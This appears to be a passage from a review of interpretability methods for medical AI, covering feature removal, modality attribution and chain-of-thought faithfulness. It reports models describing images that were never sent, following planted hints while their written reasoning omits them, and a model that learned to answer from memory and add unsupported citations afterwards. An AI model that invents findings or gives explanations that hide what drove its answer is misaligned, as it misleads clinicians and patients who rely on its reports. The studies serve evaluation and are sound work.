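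Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, had much less success with a more realistic problem, predicting whether prostate cancer would return within five years. Their 8,141 tissue samples were scanned under two protocols. A linear probe learned to tell the protocols apart, and the researchers removed the features it relied on most.

| Test images | Original activations | All sparse features | After removal |
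|---|---|---|---|
| The two known protocols | 0.684 | 0.693 | 0.696 (256 removed) |
| Four unseen protocols | 0.614 | 0.609 | 0.622 (3,500 removed) |

Most of the small gain on the known protocols came from the sparse autoencoder itself, and removing features added only about 0.003. On the unseen protocols, the best result required removing 3,500 of the 3,840 features. For one of these protocols, which used thinner slices of tissue, the AUC after removal was 0.586, compared with 0.605 with the original activations.

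Several differences between the two experiments probably explain the gap. A tissue fold is a distinct, visible object that a handful of features can capture, whereas a scanner affects every pixel. Kim and colleagues had also planted a strong shortcut, so there was a lot to repair. The relapse classifier was trained on a single protocol, so the protocol could not have predicted relapse in its training data. Witte and colleagues also chose features with a probe, so they removed information that was present, whether or not the relapse classifier used it.

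Retraining the foundation model is an alternative to removing features. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) trains the model to give similar vectors to scans of the same tissue from different scanners. This raised one model's score from 0.91 to about 0.99 on a test of finding the same piece of tissue in another scanner's images. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) does the same for both stains and scanners. It also cites a study in which scanning identical slides on different machines barely affected the AUC but changed how well the predicted probabilities matched the true rates. A hospital that checked only the AUC after buying a new scanner would miss this change.

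Kim and colleagues also used their features to look for new biology. Some models can predict from an ordinary slide whether a lung tumour has a mutation in the gene EGFR, which affects the choice of drug, but pathologists don't know how the models do it. Two of the most influential features showed "hobnail" cells, which bulge into the openings of glands. Kim and colleagues call these cells a previously unrecognised marker of the mutation. Across 530 patients, the two features' correlations with the mutation were 0.19 and 0.33, so even the stronger one accounts for only about 11% of the variation. Two pathologists helped name the features, which makes the description more reliable than an automatic label, but the marker still needs testing on patients from other collections.

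### Features that change with the random seed

Sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting weights can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several on the same language model and data. In one case, with about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared between runs. They conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up the activations, but that researchers shouldn't treat them as a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

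Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new run, and found that the stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually. As a group, they covered much the same part of the activations in each run, but each run divided that part into different features.

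Both studies concern language models, and medical models may be more or less stable. If medical models behave similarly, the Pleiades finding is fairly safe from this problem. All nine of its features tracked fragment length, so another run would probably produce features that track it too, though perhaps not nine of them. The hobnail finding depends on two features from one autoencoder. Training a few more autoencoders with different seeds would show whether those features return. With Kim and colleagues' setup, each run takes about 14 hours on a single graphics card.

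## Finding which kind of data decides

A model that receives an eye photograph and a doctor's notes may base its prediction almost entirely on the notes. It would then be of little use for discovering a new sign of disease in the photograph. Attribution scores and sparse autoencoders can describe what a model uses from each kind of data, but finding out which kind determines its prediction requires experiments on whole modalities.

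### Why training favours the easier modality

Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and one sign of it in a photograph of the retina is an enlarged hollow in the optic disc. A network needs many examples to learn that sign, but the patient's notes may contain the words "suspected glaucoma". *UniMod* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model trained on both photographs and notes uses the text as a shortcut and never learns to interpret the image well.

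The reason lies in the training loss. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the correction that reaches the weights is proportional to the gap between the prediction *p* and the label. For a patient with glaucoma, *p* might start at 0.5, a gap of 0.5. Once the model has learned to read the notes, *p* might be 0.95, so the image encoder receives a correction only a tenth as large. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *ViCoR* that this imbalance can slow or stall the image encoder's learning.

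Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, work out how much a model loses by ignoring the image V when it answers a question Q:

best loss without the image − best loss with it = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the image reduces uncertainty about the answer A once the question is known. Suppose the answer to a question is yes for 95% of patients. A model that always outputs 0.95 has an average loss of about 0.20, so a perfect reading of every image could lower the loss by at most 0.20. If the answers were split evenly, a perfect reading could lower it by up to 0.69.

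Gu and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut by also training the model to diagnose correctly from the image alone and from the text alone. For glaucoma, the combined model's AUC was between 0.850 and 0.857 across experiments, but the text-only prediction reached 0.855. For fluid around the lungs, the combined model reached 0.966 and the text-only prediction 0.964. The text for the lung cases was a radiologist's report on the same X-ray, so it would often have stated the answer.

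Gan and colleagues changed the training data instead. They calculated each example's gradient twice, once with its real image and once with the average of all the images. They used the difference to select the 20% of examples in which the image mattered most. Training Qwen3-VL-4B on that 20% gave average benchmark scores 0.5 to 3.7 points higher than training on all the examples, depending on the dataset.

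Adding up attention weights doesn't reliably measure how much a model relies on each modality, because each weight multiplies a vector that may contain very little information. For example, an attention weight of 0.9 on an image value of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a text value of 5 contributes 0.5. Attention also mixes the modalities, so a word's position in a later layer may already hold information from the image. Even when a model can pass information between modalities, doing so may have little effect on its predictions. When Gu and colleagues let the text positions attend to the image, the AUC of the text-based predictions barely changed.

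### Removing an image or swapping it

A more direct test is to remove one kind of data and measure how far accuracy falls. *PathoJev* (2026) did this with a pathology model that answers questions about tissue images. Without the images, the 9-billion-parameter version lost 6.7 to 35.5 percentage points on seven of eight benchmarks. On the eighth, it scored 28.9% without images and 25.6% with them, a difference of only three questions out of 90.

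The result depends on the model as well as the benchmark. On the PathVQA question set, the smaller model had an accuracy of 94.6% with the images, and a version with 27 billion parameters had 95.1%. Removing the images cut their accuracy to 62.1% and 86.2%, respectively.

Removing the image is a flawed test because the model still has to do something without it. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, replaced X-rays with noise or a photograph of a cat. When the multimodal models that normally used the image then answered a question about a finding, they always answered "no". They therefore kept their correct "no" answers, which reflects their default answer more than how they read X-rays.

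Swapping avoids this problem because the model still receives a real X-ray. Lotfinia and colleagues kept each question fixed and replaced the X-ray with another patient's, which had either the same label for the finding or the opposite one. A model that reads the finding should keep its answer when the label is the same and change it when the label is the opposite. The table shows how often the swaps changed answers that were originally correct.

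| System | Overall accuracy | Changed, same label | Changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| MedGemma-27B, text only | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question, whatever the X-ray showed. Mistral-Small-4-119B's answers changed with the image, but about equally often whether or not the finding had changed, so they depended on something else. The first three models clearly used the finding, but when the X-ray was swapped for one with the opposite label, about half of their correct answers stayed the same and were therefore wrong.

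The labels, which came largely from radiology reports, may account for some of that. But two radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 of these cases scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. The text-only model's average of 55.3% can also mislead, because the model scored 91.8% on one block of questions in which every finding was present. A system that always answered yes would have scored 100% on that block.

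When a model also receives notes, a swapped image may contradict them. For example, a man's X-ray might be paired with notes about a pregnancy. Shapley values that break the correlations between inputs have the same weakness. Taking the replacement image from a patient of similar age, sex and diagnosis makes such contradictions less likely.

### Dividing the credit between image and notes

Suppose a team wants Shapley values for whole modalities and measures how well it can predict a disease from each combination of data:

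| Data | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Image | 0.70 |
| Notes | 0.85 |
| Image and notes | 0.87 |

The image adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.02 if it comes after the notes. The notes add 0.35 if they come first and 0.17 after the image. Averaging over the two orders gives each modality its share of the total gain of 0.37:

image: ½ × (0.20 + 0.02) = 0.11

notes: ½ × (0.35 + 0.17) = 0.26

The image's 0.02 is probably so low because the notes already contain much of what the image shows. If a doctor has already looked at the X-ray and written "shadow in the right lung", the model gains little by finding the shadow again. The image would still be useful for a patient who has no notes yet. The share of 0.11 partly reflects that usefulness, but the 0.02 doesn't.

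But the same numbers could arise with no overlap at all. Suppose the image and the notes each yield a normally distributed score with the same spread in sick and healthy people, and that the two scores are independent among patients with the same diagnosis. If *z* is the point on the standard normal curve that corresponds to an AUC, the squares of *z* add up:

z² (both) = z² (image) + z² (notes) = 0.52² + 1.04² ≈ 1.35

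This corresponds to an AUC of about 0.88, so a completely independent image would have added only 0.03. AUC can't exceed 1, and each further gain takes more evidence than the last. A gain of 0.02 therefore wouldn't show that the image merely repeated the notes.

The interaction between the modalities is what remains after subtracting the gain that each brings on its own:

0.87 − 0.70 − 0.85 + 0.50 = −0.18

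A negative value means that the two modalities together improve performance by less than the sum of their separate gains, either because they overlap or because performance is already near the top of the scale. A positive value means that the combination contains information that neither modality has alone. *DISCERN* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two measurements. In people with the disease, the measurements tend to be both high or both low, with a correlation of 0.8. In people without it, one tends to be high when the other is low. Each measurement has the same distribution in both groups, so a rule that uses either one alone is wrong half the time. A rule that checks whether both are on the same side of the average is wrong only 20% of the time.

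The combinations have accuracies of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.80, and the interaction is +0.30. Shapley values split this equally and give each measurement 0.15, which looks like two modest independent contributions. The interaction is therefore worth reporting separately.

Two modalities can also agree because of a confounder. Zhu and colleagues describe a study of Alzheimer's disease that enrols older patients and younger controls. Brain volume and memory scores both vary with age, even in healthy people, so they would point to the same diagnosis partly because both reveal age. Measuring how much the scan and the memory test each contribute to the prediction wouldn't reveal this problem.

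What the shares mean also depends on how the team obtained the figures. They describe what the data contain if the team trained a separate model for each combination of inputs, but what one model uses if the team removed inputs from it after training. These can differ because a model might have learned to ignore an image from which another model could reach 0.70.

### Counterfactual Modality Attribution

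These shares describe a group of patients. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed Counterfactual Modality Attribution in *Which Modality Decides?* to explain single predictions and show what in the image or text was responsible. It needs only the model's output scores, so it also works on some commercial models whose internals are closed.

The method starts with one patient's image and text. Two generative models, one for each modality, generate realistic edits, and the software searches for a combination that changes the model's prediction. It then adds noise to the edited image and removes it again several times, to check that the new prediction doesn't depend on details so faint that this process erases them. It then runs the model on all four combinations of original and edited image and text, and records the log-odds of the original prediction for each. Log-odds suit this purpose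 because they have no upper limit and independent pieces of evidence add up.

Suppose a model calls an X-ray abnormal because of a hospital marker in the corner, although the report describes a normal chest. The log-odds might be as follows:

| | Original text | Edited text |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Edited image | −1.0 | −1.5 |

Restoring the image in the fully edited pair adds 2.5 − (−1.5) = 4.0, and restoring the text adds −1.0 − (−1.5) = 0.5. Together they account for the difference of 4.5, so the interaction is zero. The image contributes 89% of the difference, and the edit shows that this contribution comes from the marker, not the lungs.

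Most X-ray diagnoses ought to depend on the X-ray, so a large image share isn't suspicious in itself. Hasić and colleagues compare each patient's profile with those of a reference group and flag the unusual ones. They tested this on a classifier trained on 2,182 chest X-ray studies, after planting a hospital marker on 6% of the images as a sign of abnormality. For ordinary patients, the average shares were 19% for the image and 72% for the text. For patients whose predictions followed the marker, the shares were 78% and 16%. The method flagged all of these patients and none of the ordinary ones, though each group had at most ten patients.

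An earlier method, InterSHAP, which also separates the interaction from the individual contributions, detected the shortcut equally well, but the newer method was better at locating it. Its edits overlapped the marker with a score of 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.15 for the best alternative. Other methods had trouble identifying even the right modality. On a classifier that had to use the image because the text was irrelevant, MM-SHAP, which adds up the Shapley values of words and image patches, identified the image as the deciding modality for only 28% of inputs.

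Comparison with a reference group works well for rare shortcuts but may fail for common ones. If half of the training X-rays carried the marker, relying on it would be typical, so the comparison might miss it. Explaining each prediction also takes 45 to 71 seconds, so the method is better suited to audits than to daily use.

Hasić and colleagues also applied it to Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, a commercial model, on 47 skin cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The image's average share was 42% and the text's was 30% in the cases with the shortest written descriptions, compared with 16% and 53% in those with the longest. The link with length was fairly weak for individual cases (a rank correlation of 0.36), but it fits the idea that the image contributes less when there is more text.

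### The Mirage study

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford (March 2026) wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates, and sent them to AI models without the images or any notice that they were missing. They tested GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro from Google, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic. On average, the models described the absent images more than 60% of the time without expressing doubt or mentioning that anything was missing. When an instruction told them to base their statements on the visual evidence, the rate for most of them rose to between 90% and 100%.

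The invented findings tended to be serious illnesses. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, in prompts that falsely said an image was attached. Heart attacks, melanoma and other cancers were among the most common answers. A photograph that failed to upload could therefore lead to an urgent referral.

The second experiment used six public benchmarks, three of them medical. Without images, four of the models kept on average 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with images. On the microscopy benchmark MicroVQA, for example, GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% of the questions correctly with images and 43.8% without, so it kept 71% of its accuracy.

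The ratio makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because guessing among MicroVQA's five options would score about 20%, a third of GPT-5.1's original accuracy. GPT-5.1 kept 57% of its accuracy above chance. Guessing inflates the ratio even more on yes-or-no questions. Still, the text of the questions gives away a great deal about the answers.

GPT-5.1 generally did worse when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Many people who write benchmarks screen out easy questions by asking a model to guess without the image, but that check probably misses questions that a model can answer when it proceeds as though the image were there.

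In the third experiment, Asadi and colleagues took Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On test questions it had not seen, it beat every leading multimodal model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, though it had a considerable advantage over the radiologists because it had practised on the benchmark's style of question. The result means that the wording of the questions and answers reveals so much about which answer is correct that a high score on this benchmark is poor evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

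Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions in three benchmarks. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions. That is below chance, but the cleaning had kept only questions that the model got wrong without the image, so giving those same answers again would have scored zero.

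### Newer models and partly missing images

The companies have since replaced all of these models. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, tested 28 models, including several successors, on 1,116 questions about laboratory images in chemistry, biology and materials science. With the images removed, GPT-6 Astra pointed out that they were missing and withheld an answer in 48.0% of cases, compared with 13.1% for the older GPT-5.5. Grok 4.7 did so in 51.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.0%, though this excludes questions that Claude models refused for safety reasons. The average across all 28 models was 9.2%.

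These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the Mirage study, which gave credit for any expression of doubt and measured its basic rate without medical benchmark instructions. Han and colleagues prompted models for an answer, which makes them less likely to withhold one. The newest OpenAI models seem to detect a missing image much more often than their predecessors, but they still fail to do so about half the time.

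Sapio (2026) reports in *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* that when researchers left the images out of medical questions, Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini made up a diagnosis in 18% of cases. The models drew on assumptions about the patient's demographic group, so they were using text about the patient in place of the scan.

In a hospital, an image is more likely to be poor than absent. Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, took cases that MedGemma had answered correctly and confidently, then blurred the images or added noise in steps until they were black. At every step, the model could choose "I don't know". At the point where its rate of confident correct answers was no higher than always picking the most frequent diagnosis would achieve, MedGemma still gave a diagnosis in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and the kind of damage.

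Ahmed and colleagues trace this behaviour to the training data, which include no questions with missing or mismatched images, so training never penalises the model for answering them. Their experiments support this. Extra training on ordinary image questions raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered questions about blank or wrong images from 45% to 96%. Adding blank and mismatched images to the training data, with refusal as the correct response, lowered it to 6%.

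The full method reduced the rate in all ten models tested, but the retrained Qwen model also refused to answer about 15% of questions with a good image, up from 3%. It almost never answered when the image was blank, but it still answered 24% of questions when given a wrong image of the right type. The wrong-image case is the more worrying one in a clinic, where one patient's X-ray can end up in another patient's file.

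### The record of care as a hidden modality

Laboratory data also show when doctors ordered tests and when they didn't. These decisions amount to another modality, a record of what clinicians suspected, but they are rarely listed among a model's inputs.

For example, doctors measure lactate in the blood when they fear that a patient's organs are short of oxygen. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have the test and 20 of them die, while 18 of the other 900 die. A model that checks only whether a lactate result exists would predict death with an AUC of 0.72.

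In a 2018 *BMJ* study, Denis Agniel, Isaac Kohane and Griffin Weber measured this effect in the records of 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year. For 233 of the 272 common laboratory tests they examined, simply having the test ordered was associated with whether the patient survived the next three years. They then compared the test results with the timing of the orders, which included the hour, the day of the week and how often doctors repeated the test. Timing predicted survival more accurately than the result did for 118 of 174 tests.

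The timing of a blood test can reflect real illness. A sample taken at ten on a Tuesday morning often belongs to a routine check-up, while one taken at three on a Sunday morning usually belongs to someone in hospital whose doctor is worried. But like the chest tube in a collapsed lung, the timing is informative only because a clinician has already noticed something. Associations like this also depend on local habits. If the hospital began to measure lactate in everyone on admission, the existence of a result would no longer help to predict illness, and a model that relied on it would get worse even though the patients were the same. Zhu and colleagues cite research across several intensive care databases in which features specific to one site acted as shortcuts for predicting death.

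Leaving the order times out of the data doesn't fully solve the problem. Models usually need a number in every field, so developers often fill a gap with the average value. If hundreds of patients have a lactate of exactly 1.43, a network can learn that 1.43 means "not tested". An attribution score for lactate then combines the chemistry of the blood with the doctor's decision whether to test it, and the score alone can't separate them.

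To test whether a model relies on lactate results or on the decision to order the test, a developer can swap the results among the patients who had it, while leaving every gap in the data and every order time in place. If the model's accuracy hardly changes, it was relying on the decision to test. A Shapley calculation that treats results and orders as separate modalities would also show how much each contributes.

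## Explanations that the model writes itself

A language model can be asked why it made a prediction, but its answer may not describe what the prediction was based on, so asking doesn't replace experiments. For example, a model that predicts death from a patient's record might answer that high lactate suggests the organs are short of oxygen. That explanation is medically sound, but the model may have relied on the fact that someone ordered the lactate test.

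### How a model produces its reasons

A language model writes one word fragment at a time and computes each fragment from all the text before it. If it answers first and explains afterwards, the explanation can't have influenced the answer. Prompts therefore often ask for the reasoning first, which researchers call a chain of thought. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1, which *Medical reasoning in LLMs* examines, write out such a chain before every response. For a question *x*, the model produces a chain *c* and then an answer *y*:

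c ~ M(· | x)

y ~ M(· | x, c)

The model has access to both the question and its written chain of thought when it answers, so it can base the answer on the question alone without using the written reasoning.

Training does little to make the model describe its own workings. The model learns to write from human text, which justifies a pneumonia diagnosis by haze in the lungs and never by a hospital's stamp on the image. Later training often rewards only the final answer. The problem is worse for hidden associations, because nobody has described them in the text that the model learned from. A model that detects kidney disease from missing contrast dye would probably write about small, scarred kidneys instead of the dye.

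Accuracy scores don't show whether a model's explanation is faithful, meaning that the stated reasoning caused the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that faithfulness needs its own measure because a model can be correct even when its explanation is unfaithful.

### Planting a hint

In one test of whether a model's explanations are faithful, researchers ask it a question, then ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint is almost certainly the reason, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

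Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* with 100 questions from MedQA, a question set in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The hint was a plain statement that a particular option was correct.

| Model | Chose the wrong hinted option | Fall in accuracy | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
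| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

The models could be expected to follow the hint, since developers train them to follow instructions and a user might know the answer. The more serious problem is that a doctor reading the explanation would usually see only a medical argument for the wrong option. Claude's greater openness didn't make it more resistant to the hint. A subtler cue, three worked examples in which the correct option was always B, had little effect on any model.

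*Lie to Me* (2026) uses a wider range of hints, including a professor's opinion and an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. In a hospital, a referral letter that names a suspected diagnosis could have a similar effect.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is partly right, because a hint might prompt the model to look for arguments for option B, and those arguments might then determine its answer. The explanation would be incomplete but not false. However, it would leave out the part that matters most to a doctor deciding whether to trust it.

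### Editing the reasoning

Researchers can also alter the chain and see whether the answer changes. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions. They removed the answer from each response and damaged the reasoning, such as by cutting the chain in half, deleting a step or replacing a decisive word. They then let the model continue from there. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original score.

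Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't drive the answer. They note that this is a weaker claim than unfaithfulness, which would require the reasoning to misdescribe what did drive the answer. The test also left the original question available, so a model could ignore the damaged reasoning and work out the answer again.

They also compared answers with and without a chain in nine open models. The median model did 0.4 points worse with a chain, but Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B lost more than 10 points. Unless this was a formatting problem, writing the chain must have changed many of these two models' answers, even though the median result seems to confirm that the chain has no effect. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, similarly found that reasoning first often lowers accuracy on questions about medical images. They suggest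 that the chain can compound an early mistake about what the image shows, which would require the chain to affect the answer.

Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, provide the best evidence that written reasoning can affect a model's answer. They used two models that answer questions about medical images, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma. In each chain of reasoning, they changed one clinical detail so that the text implied a different answer. For example, "the heart appears enlarged" might become "the heart appears normal". They then presented the edited text either as outside evidence or as the model's own preceding words.

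| | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Answer followed the edit, shown as evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Answer followed the edit, in the model's own words | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Answer changed after a harmless rewording, in the model's own words | 3.3% | 0.5% |

The two studies can be reconciled. The reasoning chains that Bhowal and colleagues edited were short, averaging 11 words for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma, and often nearly stated the answer. Most of Xu and colleagues' edits damaged the argument without pointing to another answer. A model may therefore follow a conclusion it has already written much more than the steps leading up to it.

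Even the second study's experiment tested only the link from the chain to the answer, not whether the words "the heart appears enlarged" came from the heart in the image. When the researchers replaced the image with a grey rectangle, both models followed the edited evidence slightly or considerably more often.

The models were worst at following changes between left and right. When the edit was in the model's own words, LLaVA-Med's answer followed only 17% of these changes and MedGemma's followed 47%, compared with 86% and 74% for changes to whether a finding was present. The left-right figures come from only 29 and 38 cases, but an error about the side of the body could lead to surgery on the wrong side.

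### Changing the clinical facts

The remaining tests edit the description of the patient instead of the chain of thought. Xu and colleagues reversed a finding, swapped "mild" and "severe" or "acute" and "chronic", or changed the patient's age or sex. In the eleven open models, 72.9% of these edits neither appeared in the new chain of thought nor changed the answer. In one example, the edited question was about preventing chronic mountain sickness, but Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning was still about the acute form.

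However, two clinicians who checked 197 edited questions found that keeping the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. The chains rarely mentioned the new fact, which is more telling, though a good doctor might also leave out a fact that makes no difference.

A cleaner test makes a change that should alter the diagnosis. *MedEinst* (2026) presents two cases that are identical except that one patient has a history of a collapsed lung and the other has a history of a clot in a deep vein. *MamaBench* (2026) uses similar pairs written by specialists in obstetrics, gynaecology and paediatrics, and defines "diagnostic fixation" as getting the first case right and then giving the same diagnosis when the decisive fact changes. A model that does this isn't using the fact, even if its explanation cites it.

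Models are also poor at naming the facts that would change their answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested whether they could make a different answer correct by changing a case as little as possible. Few attempts were valid, and in 57.3% of the 672 invalid ones, the correct answer stayed the same.

A simpler test is to remove a fact instead of changing it. Afolabi and colleagues asked each model to quote the words in the question that supported each step of its reasoning, then blacked out one quotation at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, using six other models and 150 MedQA questions. Removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time. In one case, GPT-4o-mini cited a newborn's facial features and heart defect as signs of DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. Removing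 the facial features made no difference, but removing the heart defect changed the answer.

These percentages may make the explanations look worse than they are. Suppose the log-odds of a diagnosis start at −1 and three findings each add 2, for a total of 5. Removing any one finding leaves 3, so the answer stays the same, and the test counts all three as unused. Removing all three would reverse the answer. The same effect could explain why Bolla and colleagues found that removals changed correct answers less often (21%) than incorrect ones (40%), since correct answers probably have more evidence behind them.

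Chance can also push the figure the other way. OpenBioLLM, one of the six models, gave its usual answer only 73% of the time when the researchers repeated the same question, so two runs of an unaltered question would disagree at least 27% of the time. Removing a cited concept changed this model's answer in 28% of cases, which could be almost entirely due to chance if the removal test involved the same random variation.

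Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, dealt with chance by collecting 50 responses to each version of a question. They also removed facts whether or not the explanation cited them, so the method can detect what an explanation leaves out. For each fact, they measured how far its removal shifted the distribution of answers, and how often the explanations implied that it had mattered:

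effect = KL(answers without the fact, answers with it)

faithfulness = correlation(effect, rate of mention)

On 30 MedQA questions, the scores were 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with wide margins of error. One question described a 19-year-old with signs of an eating disorder who had collapsed during cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. It always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. These models are old now, but the method would work equally well on new ones.

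### Rewording the question

A model's answer can also depend on something that no medical explanation would mention, such as how formally the doctor writes. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) measured this with 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. GPT-4 reworded each question several times, and a second model kept only the 92,856 versions that should have the same yes-or-no answer for every possible X-ray.

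On the US images, rewording a question flipped the answer least often for a specially trained version of MedGemma (3.3% of the time) and most often for RadFM (36.8%). Small changes in framing, such as from "Is there X?" to "Can X be identified?", caused many more flips than replacing a term with a synonym.

A low flip rate isn't necessarily good, because a model can achieve one by ignoring the X-ray. The researchers therefore also replaced each image with a blank one or with another patient's X-ray. The table covers 2,499 questions about whether a finding was present.

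| | MedGemma-4B | MedGemma-27B | CheXagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped after rewording | 18.2% | 9.4% | 28.1% |
| Same answer with a blank image | 66.4% | 85.0% | 71.2% |
| Changed with another patient's image | 30.8% | 19.6% | 26.4% |

MedGemma-27B was the most consistent of the three and depended least on the image, so some of its consistency probably comes from the text alone. The Mirage study found a more extreme version of the same problem.

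Sadanandan and Behzadan then looked for the cause inside MedGemma-4B. They collected 158 clear flips and used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations for the two wordings. One feature, number 3818, often changed sharply between them. It responded to formal language, with an activation of 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?" The word "evidence" didn't explain the difference, because a casual question containing it produced an activation of only 68. When the feature was active, the model tended to answer no.

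To test whether the feature caused the flips, they subtracted its change from the activations for the reworded question:

x (patched) = x (reworded) − Δf × w

Here Δf is the change in the feature's activity between the two wordings, and *w* is the feature's direction in the activations. The intervention reversed an average of 45% of the shift in the model's preference for yes over no and restored the original answer in 23 of the 158 cases, so the feature is one of several causes.

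Switching the feature off for every question reduced the flip rate on a larger set of US questions from 15.6% to 10.8% and accuracy from 78.2% to 76.9%. The model also became slightly more responsive to the image. Switching off random features had no effect. Rewriting every question to fit one template, a much simpler remedy, lowered the flip rate to 12.4% and reduced accuracy by only 0.6 points. Combining the two remedies lowered the flip rate to 9.2%.

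The rephrased questions in PSF-Med provide a known cause to check written explanations against, although PSF-Med doesn't grade the explanations. If a model answers yes to "Big heart?" and no to the formal version, an explanation that discusses only the size of the heart leaves out why the answers differ.

### What written reasons can still do

A doctor can check a written reason, such as a doubling of creatinine since Monday, against the patient's chart even if that reason had no influence on the model's answer. Readers can also spot errors in the reasoning, as in Llama's answer about mountain sickness, which discussed the wrong form of the disease. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found in an experiment with radiology cases that step-by-step reasons seemed to help physicians judge whether a model's advice was correct. But an explanation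 can be entirely true of the patient and still leave out what the prediction was based on, such as a chest tube.

Training can make a model's reasons easier to check. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a model to search the medical literature and cite what it found. After initial training on good examples, 16.5% of its claims had no citation or cited a source that didn't support them. Further training that rewarded only correct answers raised accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%, but also raised the share of unsupported claims to 31.8%, as the model learned to answer from memory and add citations afterwards.

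The researchers then changed the reward so that a correct answer earned credit only if every claim passed a check against its own citation:

reward = correct answer (1 or 0) × all claims supported (1 or 0) + smaller terms

The share of unsupported claims fell to 4.7%, and accuracy was 75.1%. This is strong evidence that training can improve citations without reducing accuracy. It doesn't show that the cited sources determined the answer, because a model could still answer from memory and then find a source that agrees. *FaithMed* (2026) takes a related approach, rewarding individual reasoning steps according to criteria that clinicians designed.

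Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, more directly target the link between a model's written reasoning and its answer. They add a hint to a question, and a second model reads the first model's reasoning and predicts what it would have answered without the hint. Training rewards reasoning that makes this prediction correct, so the first model learns to write that the hint changed its answer when, and only when, it did. A combined score for detecting the hint's influence and avoiding false alarms rose by about 35 points.

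The improvement didn't carry over to hints that argued against an option, and in a separate experiment with ordinary variations of a question, the second model's predictions improved by only about 2 points. The trained model may still follow a bad hint, although it is more likely to say so. The questions came from general tests of knowledge, logic, ethics and law, not from a dedicated medical benchmark. A medical version could use pairs of X-rays with and without a chest tube, and reward explanations that let a reader predict how the model's answer would change.

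## Tests that show whether an association is an artefact

Suppose a hospital is considering a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, but suspects that the model relies on the type of X-ray machine. Technicians wheel portable machines to patients too ill to leave their beds, so portable films show more disease. Of the hospital's last 1,000 films, 300 were portable, and 240 of those showed pneumonia. The other 700 came from a fixed machine, and 70 showed pneumonia.

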